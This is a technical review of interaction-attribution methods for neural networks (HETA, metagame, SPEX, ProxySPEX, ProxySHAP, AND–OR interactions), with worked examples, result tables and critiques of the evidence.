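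Pramanik and colleagues say that the curvature term captures interactions, but their algorithm leaves out the mixed derivatives between tokens. It perturbs one token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, and keeps only the second derivatives within that embedding. This gives zero for both features in x₁x₂, which is a pure interaction, but 2 for x₁², which involves only one feature. An appendix defines the term to include the mixed derivatives, but each token would still get a single unsigned score, which can't show which tokens act together.

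The results are therefore evidence about single-token scores. The researchers used four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they copied a model's internal values from a text containing the evidence for an answer into a text without it, then checked whether any of HETA's top five tokens came from the evidence. At least one did in 86% of cases with the full score and 77% without the curvature term.

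On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, processing 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens took 455 seconds. Replacing the Hessian with squared first derivatives cut this to 240 seconds, but a faithfulness score based on perturbing the input fell from 0.61 to 0.52. Another of the paper's main measures is hard to interpret because its reported values reach 5.10, even though it subtracts one share of the total attribution from another and so can't exceed 1.

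### How one feature changes another's attribution

The metagame of Baniecki and colleagues gives scores to pairs of features. To measure the influence of feature B on feature A, it keeps A present and treats the other features as players in a game. The value of a set of players is the attribution that A receives when only A and those players are present. B's Shapley value in this game is the meta-attribution from B to A. A's ordinary attribution equals the attribution it receives alone plus the meta-attributions from all other features.

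In a majority vote of three inputs, A, B and C, A's attribution, measured by its Shapley value, is 0 when A is alone, 1/2 when either B or C is also present, and 1/3 when both are. B therefore adds 1/2 to A's attribution if it joins before C and subtracts 1/6 if it joins after, for an average of 1/6. C has the same average, and the two averages add up to A's Shapley value of 1/3 with all three inputs present.

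The procedure works with any attribution method that can score ablated inputs. The next table shows the results of applying several versions to x₁ + x₁x₂² when both features equal 1. "Gradient × input" multiplies each feature's value by the derivative at the input.

| Method | First feature alone | Second feature alone | Effect of second on first's score | Effect of first on second's score | Total |
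|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2 |
| Metagame on Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Metagame on integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Metagame on gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

All three metagame versions get the individual effects right, but the direction of influence is harder to interpret. Shapley values always give equal scores in both directions, each half the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. The gradient-based methods give different scores in each direction, even though the pairwise interaction in the model is symmetric. The difference comes from how the attribution method divides credit, and here the second feature gets more because the formula squares it.

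The best evidence for meta-attributions comes from models that score how well a text matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues arranged four photographs in a grid, supplied a word for each, and measured what share of the interaction linked each word to the right photograph. The share expected by chance is 0.25. On CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, an attention-based attribution scored 0.25 and its metagame version scored 0.90. The attention-based attribution could not beat chance because it gives each image region a single score, which is the same for all four words. Two existing interaction methods, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.79 and 0.86. On the larger MetaCLIP-2, the best metagame version and the better of the two existing methods both scored 0.86.

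The evidence for language models is limited. Baniecki and colleagues analysed Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, on 21 prompts in which people had marked interacting words, such as "false" and "positive". Meta-attributions recovered more of these pairs than adding up single-token scores did. But the labels record which words people connect, and the model may combine different ones. They call this analysis a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

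They also applied the metagame to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, to locate objects in pictures. Averaging each concept's map over subsets of the other concepts raised pixel accuracy from 61% to 80% on images with several labelled objects. This supports the averaging but doesn't test the scores for pairs.

### When white-box access is worth its cost

Derivatives require access to the network's weights, so they can't be used on models available only through a text interface. Their advantage is that one Hessian–vector product gives the mixed derivatives between a chosen word and all the others. Each product takes several times as much computation as running the model once. For a 300-word text with 50 points along the line, Integrated Hessians needs 15,000 of these products, while Archipelago's detector needs 90,302 ordinary runs of the model. The two methods may therefore take a similar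 amount of computation overall, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer derivatives.

The metagame can take more compute than either, because every masked input needs its own attribution. With the settings that Baniecki and colleagues used for Gemma, a 30-token prompt requires 928 masked versions. But the metagame took little compute for the image generator, because the researchers could reuse stored activations from a single run for every subset of concepts.

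White-box access is worthwhile when the features are components inside the network, because an experimenter can't ablate those from outside. It can also help shortlist pairs of words in a smooth network. The experimenter can then measure the four outputs for each shortlisted pair in the background that matters, which takes little compute and avoids using curvature to predict the effect of removing a word.

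## Finding interactions among hundreds of features

An experimenter with a shortlist of groups can measure each one directly, but with hundreds of features the shortlist is hard to get. Measuring every group of up to five features out of 100 would take about 79 million runs of the model for a single prompt, even if each group were measured only against the empty background.

Three regularities in v can let a search succeed with far fewer runs: few interactions are large (sparsity), the large ones involve few features (low order), and a large interaction usually contains interactions among fewer features that are also large (hierarchy). "Large" here refers to an interaction's Fourier coefficient, which is its weight when we write v as a sum of parity functions. SPEX relies on sparsity and low order, and its successor, ProxySPEX, adds hierarchy.

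### SPEX on six features

Kang and colleagues based SPEX on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. In SPEX, the message is which features belong to an important group, and the signal is a set of model outputs.

An example with six features, A to F, has 64 subsets. Only three Fourier coefficients are nonzero: 3 for A alone, 2 for the pair BC and 1 for the group DEF. The experimenter doesn't know this and can only run the model on chosen subsets. With no features present, every parity function equals +1, so v(none) = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. With A and B present, the parity functions of A and BC become −1, because each group has an odd number of members present. So v(AB) = −3 − 2 + 1 = −4.

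Half the sum of these two outputs is 1, and half their difference is 5. The half-sum adds the Fourier coefficients of every group with an even number of members among A and B. Only DEF has a nonzero coefficient there. The half-difference adds the coefficients of the groups with an odd number, where A contributes 3 and BC contributes 2. The two runs split all 64 coefficients between these totals, but the experimenter can't yet tell which groups contribute to each total.

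To find out, the experimenter switches one feature, adding it if it was absent and removing it if it was present, and repeats both runs. Switching a feature reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it. For example, switching D gives v(D) = 4 and v(ABD) = −6, so the half-sum changes from 1 to −1 and the half-difference stays at 5. The table gives the results for all six features, and for a second pair of starting subsets, none and BDE.

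| Feature switched | None and AB, half-sum | None and AB, half-difference | None and BDE, half-sum | None and BDE, half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| B or C | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| D, E or F | −1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Every total in the first column has size 1, and the sign reverses in the rows for D, E and F. A single group, DEF, with a coefficient of 1 explains this. In the same way, BC with a coefficient of 2 explains the last column. The totals in the two middle columns vary in size, so each column must combine several coefficients. Since BC is now known, the experimenter can subtract its contribution from the first half-difference. This leaves 3 in every row except A's, which has −3, so the remaining group is A with a coefficient of 3.

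The whole procedure uses 19 of the 64 subsets. It finds the three-way group DEF without testing groups of three one by one, and without any sign that D, E or F matters separately.

### From six features to a thousand

For a real prompt, SPEX uses eight random sets of features instead of one set such as AB. Switching the features in each combination of these sets gives 256 starting subsets, which sort the coefficients into 256 totals. With 100 features, each total contains 2^92 coefficients, but nearly all of them should be close to zero. If 100 coefficients are large and spread at random over the totals, about two-thirds of them will be the only large one in their total. SPEX repeats the process with three independent collections of random sets, so a large coefficient that shares a total with another large one in one collection will probably be the only large one in its total in a different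 collection.

Switching features one at a time would take 100 rounds for 100 features. SPEX takes only 40 because it switches a chosen set of features in each round. Each feature belongs to its own combination of these sets, so a group's members determine the rounds in which its coefficient changes sign. Kang and colleagues take the sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With the setting they use, any two groups of up to five features have different sign patterns. A decoding algorithm calculates the group from its pattern, so SPEX doesn't have to compare that pattern with those of 79 million candidate groups.

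The many small coefficients in each total act as noise and can reverse some of the signs. Decoding is certain to succeed if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the group is at most five. SPEX can therefore recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. It can sometimes exceed this limit by reversing the least certain signs and decoding again. SPEX checks that each group it finds belongs in that total and that the group's sign pattern closely matches the measurements. It then subtracts the group's coefficient from the other totals, as in the example, and continues until it finds no more groups.

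The number of runs is 3 × 256 × (number of rounds + 1), where the extra round is the one without switching. For 93 to 215 features, this is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488. It rises to only 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

### How well SPEX predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. One used 160 film reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. The other two used 100 questions each from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and DROP, whose answers require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answered the questions. The researchers measured faithfulness as R² on 10,000 random subsets of each input.

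| Task and type of feature | Number of features | Single features only | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, words | 128–255 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
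| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |

The single-feature scores are Banzhaf values, which measure each feature's average effect over all backgrounds. The scores for all pairs come from Faith-Banzhaf, which was too slow to run on the longer inputs. SHAP did much worse, with an R² as low as −17 on the longest reviews. The test is unfair to SHAP, because Shapley values have to add up to the full output and are usually estimated mostly from nearly empty and nearly full subsets.

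Including interactions clearly improves the predictions, but SPEX isn't always the best way to find them. On HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, scoring all groups of up to three sentences gave an R² of 0.72, while SPEX reached 0.67. For inputs of up to 14 features, SPEX's budget is larger than the total number of subsets, so it makes sense to test every subset instead.

The evidence for sparsity is strong for the reviews of 32 to 63 words, where about 150 coefficients explained 93% of the variance. It is weaker for the longest HotpotQA inputs, where 73 coefficients explained 63%. The remaining variance could come from a huge number of small coefficients or from larger ones that SPEX failed to decode, and we can't tell which from R².

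HotpotQA also provides human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method, calculated the share of labelled sentences in each, and averaged the ten shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order versions of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every sample size. On one question with 128 sentences, and so 341,376 possible triples, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

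This is good evidence that SPEX can locate relevant sentences in a long document, but weaker evidence that the sentences act together, because a group consisting of one labelled sentence gets the maximum score. The labels also reflect what a person would need to read, which may differ from what the model used.

### The altered trolley problem

The earlier trolley example shows how an interaction can help with debugging. In the altered puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track. The reader stands near a lever that can switch the trolley's direction, but pulling it may cause physical strain because the reader hasn't stretched. The question is whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The five people are in no danger, so the right answer is "True", but GPT-4o mini gave it only 8% of the time.

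Kang and colleagues treated each word as a feature and replaced hidden words with a marker for unknown text. Their value function, v, was the log-probability of "True", the right answer, minus that of "False". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", because together the four words favoured the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original trolley problem, in which pulling the lever saves five people.

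Butler and colleagues later found that replacing all four words nearly removed the failure. This test is stronger evidence than the surrogate alone because the edited prompts were ordinary sentences with no gaps. Running all 16 combinations of kept and replaced words would show which replacements were necessary. Replacing four other words, as a control, would show whether any large change of wording has the same effect.

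Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly on the same puzzle, answering correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts, but SPEX found different interactions in this model. One linked the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. An interaction found in one model may therefore not explain why another model makes the same mistake.

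### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per prompt takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by first fitting a substitute for the model that takes little compute, then looking for interactions in the substitute.

It first runs the model on random subsets that each keep about half of the features, then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree predicts v by splitting the subsets according to whether one feature is present, then splitting each part on another feature, and so on until it reaches a leaf with a fixed prediction. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

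The algorithm chooses each split for its immediate improvement in accuracy. If A has an effect on its own, and B changes that effect, the tree can split on A first and then on B. It then captures the interaction between A and B without a separate test of each pair. This shortcut works only if the larger interactions contain smaller ones.

The next step is to calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which requires no further runs of the model. The calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards. At a split on feature i, each group S that doesn't contain i has one coefficient from the branch where i is absent and one from the branch where it is present. The combined tree has these coefficients:

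F(S) = (absent + present)/2 and F(S with i) = (absent − present)/2.

For example, a tree for AND splits on A and predicts 0 if A is absent. If A is present, it splits on B and predicts 1 if B is present and 0 if not. The branch where A is present has coefficients of 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for B. The branch where A is absent has only zeros. Combining the two branches gives 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and 1/4 for the pair, which are the exact coefficients of AND.

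ProxySPEX then discards all but the largest coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted the model's outputs as well as the full set did. The method can also refit the kept coefficients to the original outputs if that improves the predictions.

One test for hierarchy used 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, running SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9. Each group among the largest coefficients was then compared with the smaller groups formed by removing one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also among the largest coefficients. The test is reasonable because SPEX can find a group without finding its parts.

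However, the rate overstates how hierarchical the interactions are. Removing the feature from a single-feature group leaves the empty group, which is nearly always on the list. A list with the empty group and 99 single features would therefore score 100%, although it contains no interactions. A rate calculated only for groups of two or more features would be more informative.

Fourier coefficients can also be hierarchical even when the smaller groups have no effect without the other features. The output of an AND of five features changes only when all five are present, so only the full group has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. But all 32 Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/32, because they average over backgrounds that sometimes contain the other features. Trees can therefore find many interactions whose smaller parts do nothing alone.

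### How many runs ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four tasks, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for an input of n features. For 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its usual setting.

| Task | Inputs | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
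| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama |
| Matching pictures to captions (MS-COCO) | 50 | 60–85 words and image patches | CLIP |

(The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.)

On 1,000 unseen subsets per input, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a regression that gives each feature a separate score and sets many scores to zero. The gap widened as the number of runs increased. LASSO stopped improving, as expected if the remaining variance came from interactions. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs.

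On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. The overall speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The advantage should be greater for large language models, where each run is slower.

### Interactions between training images

ProxySPEX can also search for interactions between training examples, where each run requires training a new network. Butler and colleagues analysed 60 test images using earlier results from Ilyas and colleagues, who had trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

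The redundant groups mostly contained near-duplicates, while the synergistic ones often combined different classes. One synergistic group, for a picture of a car, contained a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a stripe, each resembling the test image in a different way. Butler and colleagues suggest using such results to remove duplicates from training data while keeping synergistic examples.

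The scale is impressive, but the individual groups need further testing. Butler and colleagues ranked them by Möbius coefficients, which describe networks trained on only the two or three images in a group. Every network in the data was trained on about 25,000 images, so these coefficients are extrapolations. Retraining with and without a few of the groups would show whether the interactions occur in a normal training set.

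### ProxySHAP and exact scores from trees

SPEX and ProxySPEX are designed to predict the model's outputs with a small number of terms. Researchers sometimes want instead to estimate a particular interaction index, such as the Shapley interaction index, as accurately as possible. Two earlier methods by Fumagalli and colleagues show why this is difficult.

SHAP-IQ (2023) estimates each interaction as an average of the sampled outputs, using positive and negative weights. For the average interaction between A and B, an output gets a positive weight when both or neither are present and a negative weight when only one is. This is efficient because every run contributes to every estimate, but the noise depends on the size of the outputs rather than the size of the interactions. For example, if v is 1 for every subset, all interactions are zero, but the estimates usually won't be, because a random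 sample will usually contain unequal numbers of positive and negative weights.

KernelSHAP-IQ (2024) fits a weighted regression with a term for each group of features. It is accurate with many runs, but 100 features have 166,750 groups of up to three, far too many terms to fit from a few thousand runs.

ProxySHAP (Thies et al., 2026) combines a tree model with the SHAP-IQ formula. The indices it covers are linear, so the interaction in v equals the interaction in the trees plus the interaction in the residual, which is the difference between v and the trees' predictions. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' interaction exactly and can estimate the residual's interaction from the same runs. If the trees fit well, the residual is small and the estimate of its interaction has little noise.

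The exact calculation uses the fact that a subset reaches a leaf only if it contains all of one set of features, R, and none of another set, L. Each leaf is therefore a simple function with a known interaction index. For the Banzhaf index, a leaf with prediction c contributes

c × (−1)^(number of members of S in L) / 2^(|L| + |R| − |S|)

to the score of a group S, provided that every member of S is in L or R. Otherwise it contributes nothing. In the tree for AND, the only leaf with a nonzero prediction has R = AB, an empty L and c = 1. It contributes 1 to the pair and 1/2 to each single feature, as it should.

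Scoring one group takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The Fourier calculation in ProxySPEX can produce up to 4^d coefficients for a tree of depth d, or 4,096 at depth six, so it has to discard many of them to stay practical. In tests by Thies and colleagues, reading the leaves was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times faster, depending on the dataset and the depth of the trees.

### Why the correction can make larger groups worse

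Correcting for the residual removes the error from an imperfect tree model but adds sampling noise. For Shapley interactions, the bound on the variance of this noise grows with log n for single features and with n^(k − 1) for larger groups of k features.

The cause is that a few rarely sampled subsets have large weights. With 100 features, the interaction between A and B when all 98 other features are present has 1/99 of the total weight. Computing it requires four subsets, including the one that lacks only A and B. If the experimenter first picks a size at random and then a subset of that size, this subset comes up about once in 500,000 draws, so its output must be multiplied by about 5,050 when it does. For a group of three, the multiplier is about 167,000. Most samples miss these subsets entirely, and the few that include one can produce a very large error.

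Thies and colleagues tested the correction on 32 datasets. For pairs, it reduced the error with up to 90 features if the number of runs was large enough. For groups of three, it increased the error in datasets with more than 30 features, even with many runs. They recommend using it mainly with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k − 1) for groups of up to k. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gives the exact interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model regardless of the number of runs.

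### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets with between 12 and 1,776 features. They measured the squared error in the interaction scores relative to the size of the true scores, which they could calculate exactly. The SPEX results use R² on unseen subsets instead, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Thies and colleagues allowed varying numbers of runs, up to tens of thousands.

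ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better for pairs in datasets of about 30 features when there were many runs. For inputs with more than 1,000 features, the tree settings mattered a lot, and 2,000 shallow trees worked better than the standard 100 deeper ones.

These results are weaker evidence about language models than the number of datasets suggests. Of the 54 datasets, 46 are tables and only one involves text, with 14 features per review. Of the 25 datasets with more than 25 features, 24 were used to study models that were themselves sets of boosted trees, which gives a tree-based substitute an advantage. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point to other kinds of model on which ProxySHAP still outperformed the other methods.

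The most relevant test uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. On 200 pairs of pictures and captions with about 60 to 72 features each, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and an existing regression method for the same number of runs. The test inserted or deleted features in order of importance and measured how quickly CLIP's score changed. Adding the correction took much more computation and didn't help.

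The comparison with ProxySPEX may understate how well that method performs in normal use. Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same trees with standard settings, which isolates the benefit of the exact calculation, but ProxySPEX normally tunes its trees for each input.

### Interactions that the searches miss

The tree-based methods can fail when an interaction has no smaller parts. Suppose v is high when an odd number of five particular features are present and low when an even number are. Knowing whether any four of them are present doesn't help to predict v, because the fifth can always reverse the result. A first split on any of the five therefore doesn't improve the predictions, so there is no basis for choosing it. Butler and colleagues tested boosted trees on a sum of ten such five-way parities, and the trees did poorly.

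SPEX can find a five-way parity because it decodes the whole group at once, but five members use up its entire allowance for wrong signs, and larger groups require a setting that takes more runs. Exact parities are probably uncommon in ordinary text, but someone trying to hide a behaviour from these methods could train a model to respond to one.

A rare trigger is a more realistic problem. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, and ten of them together raise v by 3, only when all ten are present. A random subset contains all ten about once in 1,024 times, so a ProxySPEX run with 5,300 subsets would include the complete trigger about five times. The Fourier form divides the effect equally among 1,024 groups, with coefficients of about 0.003 each. This violates the assumptions of sparsity and low order, so SPEX would probably miss the trigger too.

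Faithfulness could be high despite this mistake. If the other features give v a standard deviation of 1, the trigger accounts for less than 1% of the variance over random subsets. A surrogate could therefore have an R² of 0.99 and still leave out the phrase that determines the model's answer to the full prompt.

Deleting each feature in turn from the full prompt would catch both cases, and takes 101 runs for 100 features. Deleting any word of the trigger lowers v by 3, and deleting any member of the parity reverses the parity's contribution. The experimenter can then test every subset of the features whose deletion had a large effect, which takes 32 runs for five features and 1,024 for ten. This check fails if the prompt contains the trigger twice, since deleting a word from one copy leaves the other intact. Methods that only remove features also can't find a trigger that the prompt doesn't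 contain.

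## Whether the interactions found are the network's own

A surrogate can predict a model's outputs accurately without describing how the model produces them. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several co-authors argue that one kind of surrogate does describe this. In their view, a trained network's output on a given input breaks down into a small set of AND and OR interactions, which are the network's primitive inference patterns. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, give a recent version of the argument, which has three steps:

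1. The interactions together reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input.
2. Only a few of the interactions are large.
3. These few interactions are therefore what the network computes.

The first step is true of any function, so we can't learn anything about neural networks from it. The second is a well-supported empirical finding, at least for about ten features at a time. The third doesn't follow from the other two and needs separate evidence.

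### AND and OR interactions

An AND interaction adds a fixed amount to the output when every member of a group is present, and an OR interaction does so when at least one member is. In *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate AND with "piece of cake", which means "easy" only when all three words are present. They illustrate OR with "happy and excited", where either word is enough to make a sentence positive.

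OR terms can shorten a description considerably, because a single OR term can replace the many Möbius coefficients that redundant features require.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe the usual way to extract both kinds. They choose ten meaningful words from a prompt, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and run the model on all 1,024 subsets of the ten. The value function is the log-odds of a particular next token. They then split each output into two parts,

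v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + γ(S) and v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − γ(S),

and calculate the terms as

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_and(T),

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_or(all features except those in T),

where both sums run over every subset T of S. The AND terms are thus the Möbius coefficients of v_and. The numbers γ(S) are free, and an optimiser chooses them to make the total absolute size of all the terms as small as possible, which pushes many terms to zero. The researchers keep the terms above some threshold and treat the rest as negligible.

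### An identity that holds for any function

The AND terms add up to v_and on every subset for the same reason that Möbius coefficients add up to v, and a similar proof covers the OR terms. Together with v(none), the AND and OR terms match all 1,024 outputs exactly. But the proofs don't depend on the outputs coming from a neural network, so the terms would match a table of 1,024 random numbers equally well. There are also 2,046 terms, about twice as many as there are outputs, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing them.

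Li and Zhang (2023) raised this objection to their own group's work in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warning that the interactions could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. Later papers have been less careful. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the exact match that interactions make up a language model's internal logic. The match can't support this conclusion, because it would hold whatever the model's internal logic was.

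### Why few terms are large

A short list of terms is enough for some functions but not others, so sparsity is a real finding about networks. Lou and Yan's group reports 50 to 150 large interactions per prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Across these models, the average number of large terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. Keeping only the 100 largest terms gave an R² of 0.997. For comparison, if the outputs for ten features were random noise, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would explain only about 43% of the variance.

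However, the researchers calculated this R² on the same outputs they had used to extract the terms, so it shows that the terms compress those outputs well, which is easier than predicting new ones. The counts also apply to about ten features in a fixed background, and a whole prompt could contain many more interactions.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, try to explain sparsity with a theorem about Möbius coefficients. It has three conditions:

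- No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than the total number n.
- The average output never falls as the number of features present increases.
- The average output doesn't collapse when features are missing. Measured from v(none), the average with m′ features present is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m present, for some constant p and every m′ up to m.

Under these conditions, the number of k-feature interactions larger than a threshold τ is at most of the order of n^(p + δ)/(τ|η|), where δ is a correction that the proof bounds. The factor η is the sum of all k-feature interactions divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is 0 if positive and negative interactions cancel completely and 1 if all are positive.

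Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences with three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using ten words per sentence. The average output rose steadily for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The theorem's upper bound averaged 184 to 293 large interactions out of 1,024, depending on the model, while the actual averages were 29 to 51. Sentences that violated the second condition had somewhat more, between 43 and 80, but were still sparse, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation for sparsity.

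The three conditions don't guarantee sparsity by themselves, because sparsity also depends heavily on η. Suppose each of ten features adds 1 to the output, and every group of three to seven features has a Möbius coefficient of +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each sign at every group size. The positive and negative coefficients cancel on average, so the average output with m features is exactly m. All three conditions hold with p = 1 and M = 9, yet 922 of the 1,023 nonempty groups have coefficients of magnitude 1.

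Ren and colleagues acknowledge that near-complete cancellation weakens their bound. Zhang and colleagues, who replace the last condition with a limit on how abruptly the average output can change, found that such cancellation is uncommon. Their version of η averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers. But calculating η requires the size of every interaction, and anyone who has those sizes can count the large ones directly, so the evidence for sparsity is the counts.

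Those counts could have been different, because some functions aren't sparse in the Möbius form. Ren and colleagues' examples include random noise, periodic functions, OR relationships among many features, and functions that depend on whether the number of features present is odd or even.

### Several short descriptions of the same outputs

A short description of a network's outputs may not be the only one. The majority vote of three features has at least three AND–OR descriptions that fit it perfectly and are equally good by the optimiser's standard:

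| Description | Output with one feature | With two | With three | Total absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for the AND of each pair, −2 for the AND of all three | 0 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 |
| +1 for the OR of each pair, −2 for the OR of all three | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 |
| +1 for each single feature, −1 for the AND of all three, −1 for the OR of all three | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 5 |

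No AND–OR description of this function has a total below 5, so the optimiser's objective doesn't favour any of these three over the others. But the first has AND terms for the pairs and no terms for single features, while the last has a positive term for each single feature and none for any pair. If these terms were what the network computes, it would have to compute all three descriptions at once.

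Lou and Yan's group also let the optimiser adjust each output by up to 1% of the total effect, which is the difference between the full output and the fully masked one. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) explains such adjustments by noting that a little noise in the outputs can change the extracted interactions a lot, especially those among many features. Adjustments of 1% could change a Möbius coefficient for five features by as much as 32% of the total effect, and one for ten features by ten times the total effect. The adjusted description still fits the outputs closely, so the outputs hardly constrain the terms for large groups.

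Interactions depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on all masked inputs have the same Möbius coefficients, even if their internal mechanisms are entirely different. For example, a network that adds up evidence from two features and responds only when the total passes a threshold can have the same AND interaction as a network with a unit that detects the two features together.

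Zhang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say interactions belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons, that AND–OR terms are not the only possible representation, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network models. These concessions bring their claim closer to saying that AND–OR terms are a useful summary of the network's behaviour, a claim their evidence supports much better.

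### Whether interactions recur

Li and Zhang proposed that if interactions represent something the network has learned, they should be few, recur across inputs of the same class and across networks trained for the same task, and push consistently towards or away from a class. They tested small networks on tables, images and 3D shapes. Each input had about 20 to 80 large interactions, and a list of the 30 to 100 most common ones usually covered more than 60% to 80% of those in a given input. Depending on the threshold, 50% to 95% of one network's large interactions were also large in another network, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen groups. On average, an interaction that recurred across inputs of one class had the same sign more than 80% of the time.

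The most informative experiments used networks that had little to learn. When Li and Zhang gave some training examples random labels or added noise to the inputs, the interactions recurred less often and their signs became less consistent. When colour alone was enough to tell birds from backgrounds, interactions among several image patches became weaker. These results are good evidence that the interactions reflect what a network has learned.

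These results are weaker evidence that AND–OR terms are the right units. Networks that respond similarly to masked inputs will have similar scores under almost any attribution method, including ordinary Shapley values. The random comparison is also too easy, because strong interactions tend to involve few features, while most randomly chosen groups include about half of all features. Comparing each interaction with random groups of the same size would be fairer.

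How often an interaction effect recurs in a second network depends strongly on the number of features in the group. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and measured what share of the first network's interaction effects also appeared in the second. The share was above 70% for single features and about 33% for groups of six. Single-feature terms are not interactions in the usual sense, so the effects that recur most often are the least informative about features acting together.

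### Interactions shared across language models

Lou and Yan's group looked for the same pattern in language models. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and compared pairs of open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and Phi. For each pair, they chose a next token that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign.

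Each model had an average of 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones were stronger and involved fewer words. To measure their importance, the researchers added up the shared terms and the non-shared terms separately, then calculated

κ = |shared total| / (|shared total| + |non-shared total|).

Among the more advanced models, κ ranged from 61% to 77%. The paper describes this as more than two-thirds of the prediction score, although 61% is below two-thirds. Older and weaker models, such as BERT and Falcon-7B, had lower values. The researchers suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

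Two models can have a high κ without sharing most of their interactions. Suppose the shared terms add up to 3, while the non-shared terms include positive terms worth 4 and negative terms worth −3, for a total of 1. Then κ is 75%, but the shared terms make up only 30% of the total absolute size. Lou and Yan's group interpret the cancellation as a sign that non-shared interactions behave like noise. This is plausible, but if most of the extracted terms are noise, it is hard to argue that extracted terms are the model's primitive inference patterns.

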